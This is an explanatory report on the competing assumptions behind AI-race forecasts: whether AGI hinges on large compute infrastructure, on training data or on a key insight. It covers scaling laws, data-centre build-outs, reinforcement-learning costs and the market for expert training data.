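# Does AGI need large infrastructure, large datasets or a few key insights? The competing assumptions behind forecasts of the AI race

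## What a race forecast assumes about compute, data and ideas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Forecasts of an "AI race" predict who will build such a system first, how many companies or states can stay competitive, and how long the leader will keep its lead. These predictions depend on what it takes to build AGI. Only a handful of entrants could compete if it takes data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, but a great many could if it takes an idea and some ordinary hardware.

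Forecasters often leave unstated their reliance on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger models, more data and more computing power are sure to lead to AGI. Chaudhri (2025), in *Should the AI Race Be About Bigger Models*, describes a US Senate hearing at which executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD urged the US government to boost infrastructure and promote chip exports to stay ahead of China. Chaudhri points out that this view of the race relies on the scaling hypothesis. Someone who rejects the hypothesis needs a different reason to accept the executives' advice.

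### How a large language model is made

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pre-training, the model then predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes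 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge of language and the world.

Post-training turns the base model into one that carries out tasks. One method is to continue training on worked examples, many written by paid experts. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, illustrates how specific these examples are. The firms that supply them advertise for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, consultants to write template market research, and specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files.

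The other main method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The checker might be a set of software tests, a known answer to a maths problem, or a person's rating. RL works only if some of the attempts succeed, which is one reason developers want expert examples first. Dwarkesh Patel describes RL as a way of producing data. In his account, the developer uses computing power to find good attempts, then trains the model to predict them, much as it was earlier trained to predict internet text. Compute and data are therefore not entirely separate, since a developer with enough compute and a reliable checker can produce some of its own data.

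A learner's sample efficiency is how little data or practice it needs to reach a given level of skill. By most comparisons, people are far more sample-efficient than current models. The term may cover several abilities, though. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether these are the same skill: learning to drive in a few dozen hours, inferring a puzzle's rule from a couple of examples, and spotting the trick that solves a hard math problem.

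### Compute, error and the scaling law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule estimates it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting the operations needed for each token. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about another 4N, for a total of 6N. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

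The rule gives the computing power needed for a single training run over a body of text. It leaves out the compute used to generate a model's attempts during RL, as well as experiment compute, which developers use to try out ideas before committing to a final run.

What a developer gets for the compute is a lower error, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how much lower. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and proposed this form:

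L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token). E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the text so far doesn't fully determine what comes next. A/N^a is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by experiment. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow.

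The original constants were slightly off. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published numbers made the fit worse. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph by reading the colour of each dot, then refitted the curve. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366.

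Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants the parameter penalty comes to about 0.081 and the data penalty to about 0.075, for a total loss near 1.97. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average, where a perfect predictor would manage about 16%. Ten times as much data would cut the data penalty to 43% of its value and do nothing to the parameter penalty. (These figures extrapolate beyond the models in the fit, so they are illustrations more than measurements.)

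To keep lowering both penalties, a developer has to raise N and D together. Compute is proportional to their product, so doubling both takes four times the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the best balance at around 20 tokens per parameter. A developer may well train for longer than that, as in the 15-trillion-token example above, because a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards. The basic guidance has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the method in several ways and confirmed the original findings, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still fits the same formula.

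The law has two limits that matter for forecasts. It predicts error on text, but it doesn't predict how much closer a given drop in error brings a model to doing a scientist's or an accountant's job. It also describes only one family of methods, and a different method can have different constants or follow a different curve.

Ideas enter the forecast through algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given performance. A tenfold gain means the method needs a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because much of the measured saving may come from better data. Some improvements are also scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with training compute, so they look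 small in small experiments.

Chinchilla shows that it can be hard to credit a gain to one input. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that extra compute should go mostly into bigger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, their results implied 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it did better across a wide range of tests. The improvement came from the idea of using more data, which was based on hundreds of training runs.

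### Three views of the decisive input

On the infrastructure view, AGI will come from those who can pay for the most chips, data centres and electricity. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes a position close to this, calling computing power the biggest factor in which companies can compete with the most capable models of the day.

The data view holds that models improve mainly because developers train them on more and better examples, and that the main cost of building AGI is producing those examples for one skill after another. Dwarkesh Patel argues for this view and treats compute largely as a way to develop the data.

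On the key-insight view, current methods lack something essential, and a small group could find it and then build AGI with little hardware. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

Byrnes also uses a more demanding definition of AGI than this report does. His example is a system that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without any human help. Some of the disagreement about what AGI requires is about how broadly to define the term.

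### Four costs that the debate runs together

A claim that AGI will be expensive or cheap may be about the cost of finding the method, training the first AGI, copying it, or running it. These costs can differ by orders of magnitude.

**Finding the method** takes researchers and experiment compute. According to Epoch AI, most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less hardware than the American leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Byrnes instead expects a long, unpredictable search followed by a short period of development. People have spent decades and billions of dollars searching for the brain's learning algorithm without success, but he guesses that once a prototype of the new kind of AI did anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work would take it past human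 level.

**Training the first AGI** means the final training run and its data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the data, labour and compute needed to develop a leading model from scratch today cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AGI from scratch would need about one consumer gaming chip. He bases this guess on his view of what the brain computes, and nobody has built a system that would test it.

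A trained model is a computer file, so copying it costs almost nothing for anyone who has the file, and developers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone to download. A rival without the file has to rebuild the capability. One shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing model to learn from, it helps a follower catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

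DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, is a compressed version of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. BERT was small and narrow next to current systems, so these figures may not hold for an AGI. Dwarkesh Patel thinks distillation explains much of how laggards keep up, because a rival can extract data through a model's public interface but not the training tricks behind it. If so, data can be the main expense for the leader and a modest one for everyone else.

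**Running** a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10^11 for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is tiny compared with training. The total depends on how many copies are running and how much text each one generates, and current "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Still, the compute used in the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP training run would be enough to process 45 trillion tokens in use, so whoever has the hardware to train a model can usually run a great many copies of it. Dwarkesh Patel concludes that developers can afford very wasteful training because they spread its cost over billions of sessions.

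In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that a retail gaming chip would probably be plenty to run a human-level AGI at human speed. Even if that is true, such a chip might not be able to train one.

A view can therefore be right about what one stage of AI development requires and wrong about a later stage. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, grants that today's methods are very data-hungry and that automating the whole economy with them would take a huge amount of data. But it expects developers to automate AI research first, and the automated researchers then to find a highly sample-efficient way of learning. In that case, the data view would be fairly accurate up to the first automated researchers but inaccurate for the systems that followed, and the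 missing insight would come from AI researchers running in a large data centre.

In a race forecast, the costs of finding the method and training the first system determine who can compete at all. The cost of copying that system matters most for how long a lead lasts. If rivals can distil or steal the result, a developer may spend ten years and a fortune getting there first and be ahead by only a few months. Running costs then determine how much work the leader can get out of its system while it is ahead.

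## The view that AGI needs very large infrastructure

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for the infrastructure view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit large amounts of computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. Most computer-chess researchers tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems that encoded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later overtook the statistical models. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who plan around a fixed amount of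 it build in expert knowledge, which helps in the short term but holds them back later.

This doesn't by itself make AGI expensive. If computation gets cheap quickly enough, a small group can wait until it can afford what it needs. The infrastructure view also requires the computation used by leading systems to grow faster than its price falls.

The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) gave developers a reason to keep buying more compute. Under the corrected formula, a hundredfold increase in training compute, used to increase parameters and training text tenfold each, reduces the penalties for limited parameters and limited text to a little under half their previous size. Because this improvement is predictable, a company can justify the spending in advance, but the next improvement of the same proportion requires another hundredfold increase.

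The essayist Gwern drew a much bolder conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which treats scale as the key to AGI. On this hypothesis, intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at sufficient scale. Small networks with little data memorise or learn superficial patterns, whereas large networks trained on hard and varied problems are forced to learn properly. Gwern also expected networks trained on many tasks to become far more sample-efficient. If so, current models need so much data partly because they are too small.

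Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based an industrial forecast on these ideas in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He also accounted for prices, estimating from the data that the computing power a dollar buys in top AI chips rose less than tenfold in a decade, while training compute was growing about 3.2-fold every year. Even if chips give 35% more computing power per dollar each year, as he assumed, spending on the largest cluster has to more than double annually to sustain that growth.

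### Aschenbrenner's forecast and what companies built

Aschenbrenner started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and extended the trend to 2030. He measured clusters in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. The table compares his rough figures with Epoch AI's estimates of the largest sites.

| Year | Forecast for the largest training cluster | Largest sites, built or planned |
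|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 H100 equivalents, $500 million, 10 MW | (starting point) |
| 2024 | 100,000, billions of dollars, 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000 in September |
| 2026 | 1 million, tens of billions, 1 GW | Meta Prometheus: 760,000 in May; New Carlisle: 1.04 GW by November |
| 2028 | 10 million, hundreds of billions, 10 GW | Planned: Meta Hyperion, 3.7 million in January; Fairwater Wisconsin, 2.26 GW |
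| 2030 | 100 million, over $1 trillion, 100 GW | |

The forecast has done well so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, almost exactly the rate he assumed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026, at about 1,037 MW for the computing hardware alone. Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is second at about 946 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's power figures are estimates, and about 80% of the time they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

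Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center by computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that, when complete, it will have the equivalent of 1.8 million H100 chips and cost about $58 billion. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that draws on satellite images and permits. If AGI needs very large infrastructure, this gap matters a great deal.

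Total spending has also kept up. Aschenbrenner expected worldwide AI investment of roughly $500 billion in 2026. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that those four companies alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025, though some of that money goes to things other than AI.

The comparison is too favourable to his forecast in one respect, though, because he was forecasting training clusters, and Epoch AI warns that a whole data centre isn't necessarily devoted to a single training run. xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calls this the largest training run to date and implies a total of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is around 25 times the compute of GPT-4, close to the 29-fold growth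 that his trend gives for the period, but most of the best models used far less.

The forecast for 2028 looks less secure. If capacity keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site should reach about 5 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, compared with the 3.7 million now planned. No site that Epoch AI tracks is due to come close to 10 GW. Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, so larger ones could still appear. To meet the forecast, though, a company would have to build one very quickly or train a model across several sites.

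### What the hardware is for

A single training run costs much less than the site that hosts it. The *International AI Safety Report* puts a frontier run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also gives a figure of around $500 million for Grok 4.

Cost estimates differ partly because they count different things. Quoted training costs often include only the price of renting the chips for a few months. Aschenbrenner argues that this is the wrong number because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, so a company that wants one has to build it or have it built. He therefore puts the cost of the GPT-4 cluster at about $500 million, compared with the $100 million often quoted for the training run.

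The company also uses its chips for much more than the final training run. Pre-training used to take nearly all the compute in that run, about 100 times as much as post-training for most language models, according to Epoch AI. Around September 2024, developers found effective ways to use reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and compute for post-training has grown quickly since.

Longer reasoning at run time takes hardware too, because a reasoning model can generate 30 or 100 times as many tokens before it answers.

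The chips used for training can also run many agents at once, each on a different task. A site with a million H100 equivalents can do roughly 10^21 operations a second at its peak. At a tenth of that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters, which needs 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, would produce about 700 million tokens a second. That is enough for 14 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. This only shows the scale, since frontier models may be much larger, which would reduce the number of copies. Someone who expects AI systems to do most AI research will therefore care about the total stock of chips even if training comes to need much less compute.

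Experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final training run than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. Yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. If more compute makes better models, each flagship should use more than the last, and earlier GPT generations did, each using about 100 times the compute of the one before. Had GPT-5 followed that pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

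According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. The new reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a model uses $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a developer could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI treats the tenfold figure as rough because the data are limited and the saving depends on the benchmark.

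Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself might have produced an even better model, but according to Epoch AI, post-training a model that large needed more experiments and more high-quality data than OpenAI had time for. Anthropic's models had been consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

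GPT-4.5 may also have been a better model than its reputation suggests. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a newsletter essay by tmychow, extrapolates from the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The essay finds that GPT-4.5, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, performed on trend or slightly above it. OpenAI could have got the improvement it expected from the extra compute and still found cheaper ways to improve its models. That would fit what Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer. He believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

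The GPT-5 case is strong evidence against the simple version of the infrastructure view, in which the largest training run produces the best model. It isn't the only example. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and didn't clearly beat them.

The evidence supports this view better when it is applied to a company's total compute. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. These estimates rest on press reports of OpenAI's finances and are quite uncertain.

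Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and tripling it would then nearly triple the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that "GPT-6" would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. That was a year before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and a good estimate of Astra's training compute would show whether the prediction was correct.

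### Ord on the returns to reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, agrees that RL was cheap only because developers started from so little of it, but he draws a gloomier conclusion. His paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME, a competition maths exam. One varies the compute for RL training and the other varies the compute the model uses to answer. In both, accuracy rises roughly in a straight line each time compute is multiplied by ten, but the slopes differ:

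- A hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase.
- A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase.

At the second rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times the RL compute. This fits a later chart combining o1 with its successor o3, in which accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

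Ord then estimates how much RL it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, each of which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in run-time compute. RL needs twice as many powers of ten as run-time compute for the same gain, so he concludes that one such jump would take about a million times more RL compute.

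Developers could afford the early increases because RL was a tiny part of the training cost. Suppose o1's RL compute was 1% of its pre-training compute. Using ten times as much RL would then raise the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, an increase of about 9%. Once RL compute matches pre-training compute, as a chart from xAI suggested it had for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already scaled RL up about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would require five data centres the size of Grok 4's for every chip in the original. He expected RL to produce perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the cheap gains ended. Further improvement would then have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which the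 developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of this, including that run-time compute is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already solve some of the time. It disputes how long the burden lasts, because the dollar cost of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly. It adds that the RL data are limited and that developers have probably made RL substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. Ord's slopes describe the methods of 2024 and early 2025. If a better method gets the same gain from a tenth of the compute, those slopes are a poor guide to how much compute the next gain will need.

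The million-fold figure is the weakest part of Ord's argument, because it multiplies two uncertain conversions, and one of the studies behind the first was about board games. His comparison of o3 with GPT-5 adds little support, since he infers from the pattern itself that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL. Run-time compute can also contribute to training, because a developer can train the next model on the long solutions that pass a check. Ord has a stronger case for his narrower claim that RL stops being nearly free once it is a large part of training compute. The improvement in models since he wrote doesn't refute him, because he expected some further gains from RL and more from longer reasoning.

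Even if Ord is right, large infrastructure is no less useful. His argument weakens the case for ever larger training runs, but a model that has to reason at length to do its best work needs many chips to run. A company with more chips could run its model for longer and on more tasks than a rival with an equally good one.

### Power, chips and money

Most proponents of the infrastructure view accept that the build-out has limits. Aschenbrenner thought power would be the tightest constraint, because US electricity generation had barely grown 5% in a decade and a 100 GW cluster would need more than 20% of it. He proposed using natural gas, and calculated that about 1,200 new wells could supply the fuel, that 40 drilling rigs could complete them in under a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He blamed permitting rules and climate commitments for most of the delay in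 adding power.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also names power as the main constraint but extrapolates to a much smaller machine. It projects that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would have two million chips, cost about $200 billion and draw 9 GW, less than a tenth of the power in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calculated that even campuses of 1 to 5 GW would allow training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, or 500 to 15,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Spreading a run over several sites could ease the shortage of power at any one of them. Epoch AI estimates that a 10 GW network of sites could complete a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days.

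Aschenbrenner worried less about chips. In 2024, AI chips took up less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so there was room to grow. But by 2030, the growth he forecast would require about four times TSMC's entire 2024 advanced capacity. TSMC would have to build dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and suppliers would have to expand production of memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory), which were already in short supply. He estimated that the total cost could exceed $1 trillion.

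Investors will pay for a cluster ten times larger only if the last one brought in enough revenue to justify its cost. Aschenbrenner expected a big technology company to reach $100 billion of annual AI revenue by around mid-2026, and total investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of US GDP. Spending on this scale has happened before. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at only 0.4% of GDP, but British railway investment over the 1840s added up to about 40% of a year's GDP.

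AGI itself may not require the largest of these clusters. Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough, and that the trillion-dollar cluster would be used for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder than expected. The completed Colossus 2 would cost $58 billion, more than half the price of a $100 billion cluster.

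## The view that data is the main driver of progress

According to the data view, much of this hardware is worth buying because it helps produce training data. Dwarkesh Patel, who argued for the view in June 2026, doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient over the last few years. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved their training data.

He also stresses how much work it takes to teach a model a single skill. Hundreds of experts write sample solutions, draw up marking schemes and explain their reasoning. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

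### How reinforcement learning turns compute into data

Suppose a developer wants a model to fix a certain bug and has a set of software tests that only a correct fix will pass. One round of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RL method, works like this:

1. The model attempts the task many times, say 1,000. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
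2. The checker runs the tests and scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Say 20 pass.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so each success gets a weight of +7 and each failure about −0.14.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts slightly less probable. The updated model then makes new attempts.

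The 20 successes are worked solutions that no person had to write. If each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations to generate all 1,000 attempts. That would take one H100 chip roughly four hours at a tenth of its peak speed.

A simpler method keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to predict them like any other text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used both methods for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. According to the newsletter Interconnects, DeepSeek trained the model on filtered attempts between two rounds of RL. Patel's description of RL as data production fits the simpler method best. GRPO also learns from failures and needs fresh attempts as the model changes, so the attempts it uses are less like an ordinary dataset.

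If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. When the model has a probability p of solving the task, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A model that succeeds one time in a million has a 0.1% chance, and would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance. Expert demonstrations that raise p from one in a million to one in a thousand therefore save a lot of compute, because they cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 1,000.

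Patel concludes that developers need vast numbers of demonstrations in every field. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) applies the same reasoning to past progress. Millidge thinks RL began to work on language models partly because better data had made the models good enough to earn some reward from the start.

Patel's conclusion is too strong for some fields, though. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Pre-training must already have given that model a reasonable chance of solving its practice problems. Demonstrations matter more for work that people rarely write down in public.

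### Millidge's argument and a test of it

Like Epoch AI, Millidge thinks much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is better data, and he wants them to count data separately. He compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025. Their architecture and training setup are practically identical, but Qwen3 is far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on miscellaneous web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions that target the skills people test models on.

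The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3's datasets were also bigger, which means more training compute for a model of a given size. Training on material that resembles the tests can also raise scores by more than it raises general ability. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth, and he expects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. He argues that nobody needs that knowledge, whereas maths and code are relevant to AGI.

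He admits that he offers no detailed evidence and proposes training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, with compute fixed, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a later study on Patel's website, ran a similar experiment. It took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models from scratch with combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

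The newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset builders drew on the whole web and trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent.

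The models in the study were tiny, and the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4. The study warns that data quality may matter less at the frontier, because large models have more capacity to spare for bad text. A developer who filters heavily also has to train on the remaining text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, more mixed dataset. Many improvements in model design are valuable because they keep very large runs stable and affordable, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

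*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a similar figure for data, based on informed guesswork. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 8× from better data, 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from optimising the code for the hardware. He says he is no expert and didn't check the breakdown in detail. He also expects better data to improve benchmark scores and practical usefulness more than the ability to predict text, so studies that measure only prediction error could miss most of its effect.

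The experiment is decent evidence for Millidge's account of pre-training, but much weaker evidence that AGI needs expensive data. The datasets were all public, and most came from better filtering of the same web crawl. The study didn't cover expert demonstrations or synthetic data, the kinds of data developers now pay for.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought distinguishes between three kinds of data shortage:

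- A shortage of quantity means the developer needs more of what it already has, such as more Wikipedia text or more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- A shortage of quality means the existing data teach the right skills at too low a level. Step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems, written by experts, would help.
- A shortage of coverage means that some skills are missing altogether. A developer might have many finished financial models in Excel but no record of how an analyst builds one.

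In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026, and of lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Their 2024 revision put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and predicted that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. The date moved later partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as good for training as traditional sources like books, and because Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a model can train on the same text about four times with almost no loss of benefit.

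The first deadline has now arrived. Patel puts the training sets of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the largest may be about as big as the whole estimated stock. Forethought thinks limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from scaling up pre-training. It judges that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace.

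Developers also use a lot of synthetic text, but it isn't clear how far this can stretch the supply. According to Forethought, purely synthetic data often do worse with current methods than a mixture that includes some human writing. If synthetic text adds little, pre-training will stall first, because developers can gain only so much by filtering a fixed stock of text. A stall would matter less than it would have in 2022, since many recent gains have come from RL.

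Gaps in the data's coverage are harder to fix with general methods. Forethought points out that code is abundant but few records show good research judgement. To automate AI research, a developer might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

Patel (2025) gives an example from biology in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that this was a standard image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training data. The next small task would need its own data too, whereas a human employee learns such things on the job. If he is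 right, the amount of training data needed to automate work across the economy with today's methods depends less on the number of professions than on the number of local variations within them.

### The trade in expert data

A growing industry sells products meant to improve the quality and coverage of training data. These include expert demonstrations and RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a checker. Some environments are near-exact copies of websites such as Airbnb or Amazon, and others reproduce a browser, a terminal or a file system. OpenAI's "Project Mercury" has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to Forethought. The start-up Mechanize turns real software systems into difficult RL tasks.

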